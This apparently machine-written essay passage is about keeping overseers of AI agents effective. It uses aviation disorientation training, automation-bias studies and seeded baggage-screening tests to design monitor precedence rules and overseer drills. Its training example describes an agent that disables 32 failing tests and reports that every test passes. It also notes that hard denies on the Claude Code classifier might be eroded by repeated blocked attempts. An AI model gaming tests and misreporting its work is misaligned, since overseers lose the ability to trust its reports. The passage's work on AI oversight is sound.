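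Calling in a person is sensible, but they probably shouldn't go back to approving actions one by one. A safer version would keep the agent stopped, show all the blocked actions together, and ask what the agent was trying to do. If the classifier misjudged the task because of a wrong fact, such as who owns the server, the user could correct that fact and the classifier could resume. If the agent was exceeding its instructions, the user could change the plan or end the session. The decision would then be more like reviewing a plan, which users do far more critically than approving single commands.

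Some prohibitions should also stay in force when approval passes from the classifier to the user. Anthropic has "hard denies" for actions the classifier must never approve, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address, and organizations can add their own. To run such an action, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic's announcement leaves unclear whether the fallback to manual approval counts as leaving auto mode. If it does, repeated attempts to get past the protection could remove it. Requiring a separate, deliberate step to lift a hard deny would avoid the problem.

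### A precedence rule for AI overseers

Which source should come first depends on whether there is time for a useful check, whether people can undo a mistake, and how well the instrument has performed on similar cases. An organization can work these out for each kind of action before it starts the agents:

| Situation | What happens first |
|---|---|
| No time to check, a false stop is easy to undo, and the instrument has tested well | The instrument stops the action, and a person can release it later |
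| No time to check, and a sudden stop could do lasting harm | The system moves to a safe state that people have prepared and tested |
| Time to check, and the action is hard to undo | The action waits until both the instrument and a person approve it |
| Time to check, and the action is easy to undo | A tested instrument decides, and people review a sample |
| Nobody has tested the instrument on this kind of case | Its alarm can pause the action, but its silence can't approve it |

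Auto GCAS fits the first row. So does a monitor that stops an agent from publishing a customer list, because the company can publish it an hour later if the alarm was false. An alarm on a hospital's scheduling system belongs in the second row because shutting the system down could harm patients. The safe state might be to keep the current schedule available and block further changes. Deleting the last backup belongs in the third row, and editing a draft web page belongs in the fourth.

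The last row matters whenever a new model arrives, because earlier test results may no longer apply. Until somebody has repeated the tests, a person has to approve actions that are hard to undo, or the organization has to withhold the permissions that allow them. If there are too many such actions for people to review carefully, withholding permissions is the better choice.

The threshold for blocking shows when an instrument is good enough to act alone. In the earlier example, an alert from the Claude Code classifier justified blocking immediately when a miss was 50 times as bad as a wrong block, but should prompt a check when a miss was only four times as bad. The organization can do this calculation in advance much more easily than an overseer can while an agent waits.

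The rule also has to cover conflicts between instruments. ICAO's rule does this by ranking a stall warning above TCAS. The company with the security monitor and the automatic restart program could use a one-sentence rule: "No program may restart an agent that the security monitor has paused." The same wording should appear in the software, the manual and the training. The Tupolev crew had a rule against maneuvering opposite to TCAS, but other written guidance conflicted with it.

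Even then, designers should expect people to break the rule. TCAS can reverse its orders when a crew flies the wrong way, but the situation at Überlingen didn't meet the conditions for a reversal. According to the FAA, a 2008 version of the software allows reversals in more cases where both aircraft are climbing or descending together. An AI monitor could similarly keep checking the agent after an overseer releases an action, and stop it again if its next steps differ from what the overseer approved.

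### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated indication without looking for evidence against it.

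The article guarantees that overseers can override the system, but it doesn't generally rank an overseer's impression above an instrument's reading. A monitor may therefore stop an action first, as long as a person can still intervene. A company that never let its overseers override the monitor could violate the article, especially if the monitor were part of the high-risk system.

The article does set a precedence rule for one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. This case resembles the third row of the table, because a wrongful arrest is hard to undo and there is usually time to check.

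The EU has delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents*. They add that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk under the Act, and argue that its approach to oversight is poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. A company running 1,000 coding agents may therefore have no duties under Article 14 even after 2028, and would have to write its own rule for which source to obey.

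## Training overseers to act on the instrument

A precedence rule helps only if people follow it when it feels wrong. Most of the pilots who disobeyed collision warnings in EUROCONTROL's radar study presumably knew the rule. An overseer may know that a monitor's alarm takes precedence and still release an agent whose explanation sounds sensible. On balance, experiments suggest that people need to practice acting on an instrument in situations where their own intuition can't give them the answer.

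### Trusting a cue without relying on it

Vimal, Panic and colleagues (2023), in *Vibrotactile feedback as a countermeasure for spatial disorientation*, strapped 30 blindfolded people into a rotating device and asked them to keep it balanced with a joystick. The device behaved like a broom standing on end, which falls faster the further it leans:

acceleration away from balance = 600 × sin(tilt) degrees per second squared

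The researchers capped the acceleration at 180. Without correction, a tilt of 1 degree would grow to 60 degrees in about 1.5 seconds, at which point the device stopped and reset. Participants therefore had no time to reason about each correction.

On the first day, participants sat upright, so tilting changed the direction gravity pulled on their bodies, and they could feel which way they were leaning. On the second day, they lay on their backs and rotated like the hand of a clock lying on a table. Gravity now pulled the same way at every angle, and they quickly lost track of their position.

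Twenty of the 30 wore four vibrators on each arm, which always accurately indicated how far the device was from its balance point. The vibrator nearest the shoulder switched on at 1 degree, and the others at 7, 15 and 31 degrees.

Ten of the 20 also received special training on the first day. The researchers moved the balance point by up to 30 degrees, so that sitting upright felt right but made the device fall. In eight of the trials they didn't tell participants where the new point was, and participants had to search for the angle at which the vibration stopped. Another ten people had the same training without vibrators. The table gives the standard deviation of the device's angle in degrees, so a lower number means steadier balancing:

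| Group | Upright, end of day 1 | On their backs, first block | On their backs, fourth block | Fifth block, vibrators off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | 9.1 | 22.3 | 20.4 | 20.3 |
| Cues only | 7.2 | 16.8 | 14.8 | 19.3 |
| Cues and training | 4.7 | 11.6 | 8.0 | 15.0 |

The vibrators helped from the start, but people who had them without the training improved little over the second day. Those who had both kept improving, and by the fourth block their variability was a little more than half that of the group with vibrators alone.

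The cues-only group trusted the vibrators, rating their trust at 84 percent on average, compared with 92 percent for the group that also had the training. Its members also knew they were disoriented. Ninety percent of the people with vibrators said their own sense of position conflicted with the cues. The training did not remove that conflict, but it helped people balance correctly while the conflict continued. Stott (2013) points out in *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* that a pilot can be aware of an illusion without being disoriented.

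Vimal and colleagues think the cues-only group had learned to ignore the vibrators. On the first day, they could already sense the balance point from gravity, so they could do well without attending to the cues. Something similar could happen to an overseer who first uses a monitor on easy cases. If the overseer can get every answer right just by reading the agent's work, they may come to like and trust the monitor without learning to depend on it.

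The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of setting one's own sense aside. The training also included advice on using the joystick, and the group with both cues and training was already the steadiest at the end of the first day, so some of its later advantage may have been ordinary skill. But advice and practice alone can't explain the result, because the training-only group had both and did worst.

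Switching off the vibrators gave a first indication of whether people had come to depend on them. Both groups that had used them got worse, but neither did significantly worse than the group that had never had them. This is mildly reassuring, but with ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, and two days is too short to lose much skill.

*The effect of vibrotactile feedback on performance, perception and trust* (Vimal, DiZio and Lackner, 2025), a follow-up study, found that special training isn't always necessary. Participants were tilted back by different amounts to imitate weaker gravity. In the first experiment, 13 people with vibrators balanced better than 13 without, but both groups got worse as the simulated gravity weakened. Trust in the vibrators stayed between 80 and 85 percent throughout, so it again indicated little about how well people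 used them.

In the second experiment, 13 other people had 16 consecutive trials in simulated lunar gravity, with vibrators but no special training. Their performance fell at first and then returned to its upright level on most measures. They still drifted slightly more than before and remained confused about their position. Vimal and colleagues suggest that the vibrators strengthened a weak but still useful sense of gravity, which participants lacked when they lay flat.

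This suggests that ordinary practice may be enough for overseers when their impression is weak but correct. Special practice matters more when a harmful case looks exactly like a harmless one. But the participants were young adults performing a fast physical task, and their cues were never wrong. Overseers usually have longer to think, and they have to learn both when to follow an instrument and when it is wrong.

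### The 1954 experiment behind the 178 seconds

The life expectancy of 178 seconds in cloud comes from *180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954), a University of Illinois bulletin that did not measure time to death. Twenty pilots with no instrument experience flew a light aircraft wearing blue goggles behind amber windows, which let them see the panel but not outside. The researchers also covered the artificial horizon and two other instruments.

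Nineteen pilots entered a graveyard spiral, and the other pulled the nose up almost into a stall. On average, the aircraft reached a dangerous condition and the instructor took over after 178 seconds. Times ranged from 20 seconds to 8 minutes, and seven pilots lasted 65 seconds or less.

The pilots then learned an emergency procedure for turning around and flying back out of cloud. The pilot first lets go of the control wheel, then lowers the landing gear and sets the trim and power to positions marked in advance, so that the aircraft settles at a safe speed by itself. The pilot uses only the rudder pedals to keep the turn needle centered and then to turn gently until the compass shows the opposite heading. Pilots spent an average of about two hours flying under the goggles, including the tests.

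Afterwards, each pilot tried the procedure three times, and 59 of the 60 attempts succeeded. In the other, the pilot forgot to reset the power and descended steadily until the instructor pointed it out at about 100 feet.

Bryan and colleagues considered letting go of the wheel the hardest step psychologically and in many respects the most important. It stops pilots from moving the controls in response to a false sense of balance. When the researchers later invited the pilots to try their own ideas, two held the wheel to smooth out the aircraft's pitching, but they made it worse, noticed almost at once and let go. A company could add a similar step to its oversight software by disabling the "approve" button during an alarm until the overseer has opened an independent record.

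The experiment probably overstates what two hours can teach, because pilots were first tested on flying straight and level by any method they liked, then on a procedure they had rehearsed. It also had no comparison group, and the final test came at the end of the course, so the results can't show how long the skill lasted. Still, the improvement is too large to dismiss, and it shows that a short, narrow procedure can work for people who haven't mastered the whole subject.

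Two features of the course would also suit overseers. The first lesson was designed to let pilots fail because, according to the instructor's guide, students had to be convinced they could not fly on instruments before learning what to do about it. The second feature was a final task that the course had not prepared pilots to do, which was to reach a particular place without outside vision. The researchers added it in response to critics who worried that graduates would start flying through cloud on purpose. According to the magazine Flying, three hours of more general instrument instruction for private pilots replaced the course in 1960.

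### Does disorientation training carry over to flight?

Modern programs use lectures, rotating chairs and simulators to show pilots what disorientation feels like. Pilots generally like the training, but it is harder to establish whether it changes what they do in the air. This is partly because past research has mostly focused on pilots' subjective experience, as Kim and Kirollos note in their review of 118 works.

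Pennings (2020), in *Spatial Disorientation Survey Among Military Pilots*, analyzed questionnaires from 368 Dutch pilots, 92 percent of whom had received some disorientation training. They rated the training 7.7 out of 10 on average, and those who had received more of it rated it slightly higher. But the amount of training had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how aware of disorientation they considered themselves, although awareness was one of the training's goals.

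Its correlation with the number of types of disorientation pilots reported was only 0.09. Even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret, because a pilot who reports more types may recognize them better or may have experienced more. The survey also relied on pilots' memories of their whole careers, and they can't report episodes they never noticed.

Pennings concludes that the survey provides some evidence that training transfers to flight, which seems generous. The best support is in the pilots' accounts of serious incidents, many of which ended well because someone carefully compared the instruments or handed control to the other pilot. Those are the right responses, but we can't tell from the accounts whether pilots learned them in disorientation training.

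Socha, Došel and colleagues (2024) collected more direct evidence in a Czech simulator program. They tested 114 pilots, from people starting instrument training to experienced professionals, in two sessions about a week apart. Each session included one flight without illusions and one with illusions produced by the cabin's movement.

In the second session, 80 pilots said they had improved. Many said the sensations were still strong and unpleasant, but they now understood them and concentrated more on the instruments. Their ratings of how intense the illusions felt did not change significantly, so, as in the balance experiments, they may have coped better without the sensations easing much.

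The flight data modestly support the pilots' accounts. The somatogravic illusion led pilots to lose height after takeoff. An algorithm that grouped takeoffs by altitude profile placed 83 of 114 illusion flights from the first session in the group typical of the illusion, but only 60 of 114 from the second, so the pilots' responses had apparently become less distinctive. The study had no comparison group, however, so greater familiarity with the simulator could have produced the same change. One pilot lost control completely in the second session, during an illusion they had already experienced in the first.

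The program was also popular. *Methodology of Vestibular Illusion Training Using a Flight Simulator* (Socha, Došel and colleagues, 2024) reports that 19 of 25 instructors wanted such training to be mandatory, and 110 of the 114 pilots recommended adding it to pilot training. But the instructors found the simulated leans unrealistic, and the researchers dropped that illusion from the final flights. An organization training AI overseers should expect the same gap between the training's popularity and the evidence that it works, and should measure overseers' decisions as well as their satisfaction.

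*Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* adds detail about what happens during an episode. The researchers interviewed 13 pilots, whose experience ranged from about 300 to 19,000 flight hours. The pilots described a common sequence once they realized something was wrong:

1. They looked at the instruments, almost automatically, and avoided reacting to the sensation.
2. They worked out what the aircraft was actually doing, which usually took from a few seconds to tens of seconds.
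3. They corrected the controls if necessary, usually within seconds.

The false feeling often outlasted all three steps. It could last tens of seconds, or many minutes if the pilot stayed in cloud. Most pilots estimated that they had taken 1 to 15 seconds to recognize their disorientation, depending largely on how often they checked the instruments. These estimates came from memory, and nobody can directly observe when a person's sense of position becomes wrong.

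Eleven of the 13 said training helped them recognize disorientation, but it seemed to help much less with responding to it. Knowing the name of an illusion rarely made a difference while it was happening, and general practice in recovering from unusual attitudes was more useful. For an overseer, a lecture on automation bias may be a reasonable start, but it is no substitute for practicing what to do when an alarm contradicts a convincing explanation.

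Some pilots also said that simulators lack surprise, because anyone who comes for disorientation training expects to be disoriented. Any exercise for overseers will have the same weakness.

### A proposed exercise for AI overseers

The exercise proposed below combines the moved balance point from the vibrator experiments with the early failure from the 1954 course. It also adds an instrument that is sometimes wrong, which neither of them had.

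Each training case pairs an AI agent's account of finished work with the reading of an instrument that had access to other records. In some cases, a fluent account hides a harmful action that only the instrument reveals. For example, an agent may report clearly and modestly that it has repaired a payment program and that every test passes. The instrument, which reads the test program's records, shows that only 180 of 212 tests ran. The agent had disabled the other 32 because they failed.

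In other cases, the account is almost the same, but all 212 tests did run and pass. These cases serve the same purpose as the moved balance point. If true and false accounts are equally polished, a trainee can't do well by reading more suspiciously and has to use the instrument.

In a smaller number of cases, the instrument is wrong and the trainee can find out why. It may flag the deletion of a database that the server's records identify as a disposable copy, or it may miss the upload of a password file because it received only 40 of the 60 log entries.

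A trainee would work through each case in five steps:

1. Read the agent's account, decide whether to stop or allow the action, and rate confidence in that decision from 1 to 5.
2. Look at the instrument's reading, including how much of the data it received.
3. Open an independent record if the reading conflicts with the first decision or the instrument is missing data.
4. Make a final decision. To cancel an alarm, write down the confirmed fact that explains it.
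5. See the correct answer immediately, together with the evidence that could have revealed it.

The first decision serves the same purpose as the first flight in the 1954 course. By the end of a session, trainees have a record of how they would have done by reading alone. Most people will probably find that more persuasive than hearing about someone else's mistakes.

### One session of 20 cases

Suppose a session has ten harmful actions and ten harmless ones, in random order. The instrument catches eight of the harmful actions and raises false alarms on three of the harmless ones. The results below are invented:

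| Kind of case | Cases | Instrument | Right decision | First decision correct | Final decision correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful action behind a polished account | 8 | Alarm | Stop | 1 | 5 |
| Harmful action, instrument missing data | 2 | No alarm | Stop | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless action, false alarm | 3 | Alarm | Allow | 3 | 2 |
| Other harmless actions | 7 | No alarm | Allow | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | | | 9 | 15 |

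The trainee got 9 of 20 right by reading alone, slightly worse than chance. The trainee approved nine of the ten harmful actions and stopped two harmless ones that had clumsy accounts. With the instrument, the trainee got 15 right.

A person who simply obeyed the instrument would also have scored 15, so the total says little about whether the trainee used it well. The difference is in the errors. The trainee found one of the instrument's misses and correctly cancelled two false alarms, but also dismissed three true alarms. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a wrong block, as in the earlier example, the errors cost:

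trainee: 4 misses × 50 + 1 wrong block = 201

simple obedience: 2 misses × 50 + 3 wrong blocks = 103

By this measure, the trainee's judgment made the result almost twice as bad. The instructor should therefore examine the written reasons for the three dismissed alarms. If one reason is "the agent explained why the tests were unnecessary," the trainee has treated the agent's explanation as evidence that the explanation is true. The instructor should show the trainee the record that contradicts it and include a similar case with a different explanation in the next session.

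The two cases with missing data train overseers not to defer to the instrument automatically. An overseer who has learned only to obey it will allow both, but one who checks its data before accepting the lack of a warning can catch them. A trainee who follows all five steps correctly can get all 20 cases right.

The session would make harm seem far more common than it is. Eight of its 11 alarms are true, or 73 percent, whereas only 17 percent were true in the earlier example with 1 harmful action in 1,000. The session has to overrepresent harm, because otherwise a trainee might need thousands of cases to see ten harmful ones. The instructor should explain this overrepresentation at the start and give trainees the instrument's measured error rates for their actual work. The exercise should teach them what counts as a reason to cancel an alarm, rather than how often alarms are false.

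One session is also too short to certify anyone. A trainee who stops five of eight harmful actions after an alarm could have a long-run rate of about 24 to 91 percent (95 percent confidence interval). Several sessions with new cases would narrow that range and make it harder for trainees to succeed by remembering particular tricks.

A later session could end with a case that the trainee can't settle from the available records and would have to pass on, keeping the agent restricted. Like the final task that Bryan and colleagues added, this would remind trainees that the procedure they have learned has limits.

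### What existing studies suggest about the exercise

Older evidence supports letting trainees experience instrument failures. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it. A small experiment with an industrial simulation can't establish how many failures to include.

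If a good instrument is wrong in too many training cases, such as the quarter in the example, trainees may start to distrust it at work. Requiring a reason for cancelling an alarm gives some protection, because distrust alone doesn't count as one. A trainer could also begin with sessions in which the instrument is always right, as the vibrators were, and, once trainees reliably use it, add cases where it fails. Which order works better is an open question, but trainers could easily test it by giving different groups the same cases in different orders.

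Some evidence also supports asking overseers to decide before they see the instrument. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestions, including having them decide first. Taken together, these methods reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An exercise's popularity may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works, as it was in pilot training.

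That experiment studied people who follow an AI too readily, but an overseer can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who has just written "allow, confidence 5" may want to defend that decision when an alarm appears. The first decision should therefore count only toward the trainee's private record, and the instructor should praise trainees who change their decisions in response to good evidence. In daily work, too, recording an independent judgment helps measure it but may make it harder to give up.

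The theoretical case for immediate feedback is stronger than the direct evidence for it. The reanalysis by Berger and colleagues and the programmers' experiment both suggest that feedback may help, but neither directly compared feedback with no feedback. The proposed exercise gives more specific feedback than either, since it shows trainees which record they should have trusted as well as whether they were right.

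None of these studies tested the whole exercise on people overseeing AI agents. A fair trial would randomly assign new overseers to three groups. One would receive a lecture and written rules, another would practice with an instrument on cases that a careful reader could solve without it, and the third would do the proposed exercise. All three would spend the same amount of time and receive equally prompt feedback, so that neither factor could explain a difference in results.

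The final test should use a different AI model and unfamiliar kinds of harm, and include both true and false alarms. Researchers should separately count the true alarms that overseers dismiss and the instrument failures they catch. If the exercise only made overseers more likely to obey the instrument, they would dismiss fewer true alarms but catch no more failures. The exercise would be worth adopting if overseers dismissed fewer true alarms without catching fewer failures, even if they still found the agent's explanation convincing when they pressed "stop."

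## Checking that the discipline lasts and has not become blind deference

Suppose a company trains its overseers not to cancel an alarm without a confirmed fact, and six months later none of them has broken that rule. The training may have lasted, or the overseers may have stopped looking at anything except the alarm. Their manager can't easily tell which from ordinary work, because both kinds of overseer behave the same way until the instrument is wrong.

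### How an aid changes what people notice

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied this problem in the 1990s with computer aids for pilots. They count two kinds of error as automation bias. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the aid didn't announce it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid without checking it or despite evidence against it. Omission errors are also a typical sign of complacency, which means watching less closely because the automation usually catches problems.

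*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew eight short simulated flights. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, watch a set of gauges, and press a button whenever the aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always accurate. Of the 100 events that mattered, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

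Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the six unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for students without it. They also followed 65 percent of the aid's wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Yet on average they underestimated the aid, thinking it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. As in the balance experiments, people's stated trust was a poor guide to how they used the aid.

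The aid still improved the overall score:

| Who responded | Correct responses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Students without the aid | 83.7 |
| Someone who always did what the aid indicated | 88 |
| Students with the aid | 88.7 |

Students using the aid got about five of the 88 events it handled correctly wrong, and got between five and six of the 12 it handled incorrectly right, so they were about as accurate as the aid alone. Students without the aid handled nearly all of those 12 correctly.

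Skitka then tried several remedies with 144 other students. Adding a second crew member made no detectable difference, and neither did telling people that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

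Professional pilots made the same mistake. Aviation Today (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system gave a false message that an engine was on fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

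### Wrong advice from an AI

A recent trial found a similar effect in doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

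Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 8 to 20. Since half of the cases had correct advice in both groups, the loss on the cases with altered advice may have been about twice as large. No group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

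Experience gives some protection against blind deference. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced radiologists and from 80 to 20 percent among the least experienced.

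A simple warning has had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified images of cells with help from a simulated AI. When the AI was wrong, they made errors 35 percent of the time without a warning and 32 percent with one, compared with 4 percent for people who had no AI. The warning helped more in a later phase, when error rates were 24 percent without it and 15 percent with it.

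People also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) reports that doctors examining the esophagus with AI help disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 percent of cases. A useful test therefore has to count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they accept bad advice.

### Does relying on AI wear skills away?

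Complacency can disappear as soon as someone starts paying attention again. Loss of skill is more serious, because the person who takes over from a failed instrument may no longer be able to do the work. In the balance experiments, people whose vibrators were switched off did no worse than people who had never had them, but they had used the vibrators for only two days.

The best-known evidence for a longer effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. It measured the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

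Four Polish centers began using AI to detect adenomas during colonoscopies in late 2021. Ynetnews, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that 19 experienced doctors performed all the examinations analyzed. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4 percent) before the AI was introduced, and in 145 of 648 examinations without AI afterwards (22.4 percent). HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop, which remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

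The main criticism is that the study compared different patients before and after the AI was introduced. Once the AI was in place, the centers decided at random which examinations would use it, so doctors could not choose easier patients for the unaided ones. But whether an examination took place before or after the AI's introduction could not be randomized, so detection might have fallen anyway if workload or the mix of patients changed that winter. A comparison with centers that never adopted AI would have shown whether it did. The study also covers only about half a year.

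Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and was unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like within three months. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a system that pointed things out. Romańczyk told Fortune that the result was a surprise and suggested overreliance as part of the explanation (Rogelberg, 2025). The distinction matters to a team leader because less careful searching may improve within days of feedback, while a lost skill needs weeks of practice.

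Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the worry to AI oversight and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They argue that people who approve an agent's work do less of that work themselves, so they have fewer chances to look for evidence and question it. Experts get out of practice, and beginners may never learn the skill. Both then approve more quickly and on weaker grounds, which makes it more dangerous to train the next agent on their approvals.

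Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize while following a plan with many steps. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't establish that it will fail. The evidence for fading attention is fairly direct, including the drop in catch rate among Anthropic's testers within a single session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from people using AI for other work, such as writing essays. It doesn't yet include a study that tests the same overseers, without their instruments, at intervals over a year or more.

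### What instrument pilots must do to stay current

Aviation regulators don't wait for proof that a particular pilot has become rusty. To fly an airplane on instruments in the United States, a pilot in command must have done three things within the previous six calendar months, under section 61.57 of the federal aviation regulations:

- flown at least six instrument approaches
- practiced holding procedures, in which the aircraft circles in an assigned pattern
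- intercepted and tracked courses using electronic navigation systems

Practice in an approved simulator counts, and so does flying in clear weather with a device that blocks the outside view. A pilot who falls behind on this practice may not fly on instruments but has another six months to catch up. After that, only a proficiency check by an examiner, an authorized instructor or another approved person restores the privilege.

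The rule counts the six approaches but doesn't measure how well the pilot flew them, which only the proficiency check does. The rule also maintains one skill, using the instruments. An overseer needs that skill, but also has to be able to judge an agent's work when the instrument is missing or wrong.

A company could therefore require two kinds of recent experience. For example, in any three-month period, each overseer might have to review 20 pieces of work without any instrument and resolve ten conflicts between an instrument and a convincing account. Anyone who fell behind would stop approving consequential actions until they caught up, and anyone with a longer gap would have to pass a test. These numbers are guesses, and a company should adjust them once it knows how quickly its overseers' scores fall.

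The practice should include finding out what has gone wrong. Inside Science describes a simulator study in which Casner's team tested 16 pilots with simple failures of the airspeed, altitude and heading indicators. The pilots were fairly good at noticing a problem but much worse at troubleshooting it. The team recommended extra practice, in flight or in simulators.

### Images of weapons in real luggage

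Airports have used seeded cases on a large scale for years. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the software inserted the object. If it did, the screener examines the image again with the object removed. If not, staff inspect the bag further.

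Inserted images give screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear when they search, and the inserted images counteract this. In the European Union, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold must take additional training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the scores reflect how well screeners detect real prohibited items. They analyzed about 1.2 million inserted images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, and compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry such items through the checkpoint. Screeners with better scores did better in the covert tests, with nearly one and a half times the odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in score.

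But the scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. They caught 79 percent of those, a lower rate than for inserted images. Some inserted images are recognizable as fake, for instance when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found poor alignment in almost one image in six. They estimate that without poor alignment, screeners would have missed 12.8 percent of the inserted threats instead of 11.7 percent. This effect is small, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

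Average scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't determine whether screeners had improved or had come to recognize the images. The system also measured only hits, not false alarms. A screener who learns that a suspicious object was not an inserted image may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Neither study compared screeners who saw inserted images with screeners who didn't, so neither shows how much the practice improves detection.

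### Scoring the person, the instrument and the two together

The same method can show whether an oversight team adds anything to its instrument. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to be effective. People can take over when the AI fails, they can detect its errors, or they can reach "synergy," where people and AI together do better than either alone. Testing for synergy requires scoring the monitor alone, the overseer alone, and the two together on the same cases.

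A colleague prepares four kinds of seeded case: harmful actions that the instrument flags, harmful actions it misses, harmless actions it flags, and harmless actions it passes. Two overseers review each case, one with the instrument's reading and one without, and they swap roles from case to case. The software must prevent any seeded action from running. Overseers should know that seeding takes place, but not when.

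Having one overseer decide before seeing the reading would take less effort, but it can change the behavior the test is meant to measure. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), people followed AI advice less when they saw it after making a judgment that it contradicted. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice 84 percent of the time, but also kept a wrong answer against correct advice 41 percent of the time. A team that decides first in its daily work should take the test that way too.

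Here are invented results for a team that completed 60 cases of each kind:

| Kind of case | Instrument alone correct | People alone correct | Together correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, instrument flags it | 60 | 33 | 57 |
| Harmful, instrument misses it | 0 | 24 | 9 |
| Harmless, instrument flags it | 0 | 51 | 21 |
| Harmless, instrument passes it | 60 | 51 | 58 |

The first row suggests that the discipline has lasted. People acted on 57 of 60 true alarms, although they would have caught only 33 of the 60 harmful actions by themselves. The second row shows deference. People caught 24 of the harmful actions that the instrument misses when they worked without it, but only nine when they saw that it had raised no alarm. A gap that large would rarely occur by chance. In the third row, people accepted most of the false alarms that they could have cleared.

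Half of these cases are instrument errors by design, so the team leader has to weight the rows by how often each occurs in real work. Suppose the instrument catches 83 percent of harmful actions and flags 0.4 percent of harmless ones, as the Claude Code classifier did in Anthropic's March tests. The hit rate for people and instrument together is then

0.83 × 57/60 + 0.17 × 9/60 ≈ 81 percent

The same calculation gives the other figures:

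| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 52 percent | 15 percent |
| Instrument alone | 83 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Together | 81 percent | 3.6 percent |

This team does no better than its instrument at stopping harm, and it stops nine times as many harmless actions. Dismissing three true alarms lowered the team's hit rate by about 4 percentage points, while catching nine harmful actions that the instrument missed raised it by less than 3. The difference between the team's 81 percent and the instrument's 83 percent could easily be chance, so the test doesn't show that people make the team worse at stopping harm. But if they acted on every true alarm and searched as carefully as they do without the instrument, the combined hit rate would be about 90 percent, so retraining is worth trying.

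The test doesn't cover taking over after a failure, which needs a separate drill. With the agents confined to a test environment, the team leader can switch off the monitor without warning and time how long the team takes to notice and put the agents in a safe state.

### How many cases are enough

A perfect score on a short test proves less than most people expect. Suppose the team catches all 60 harmful actions of one kind. If its true miss rate is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The largest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5 percent of the time comes from

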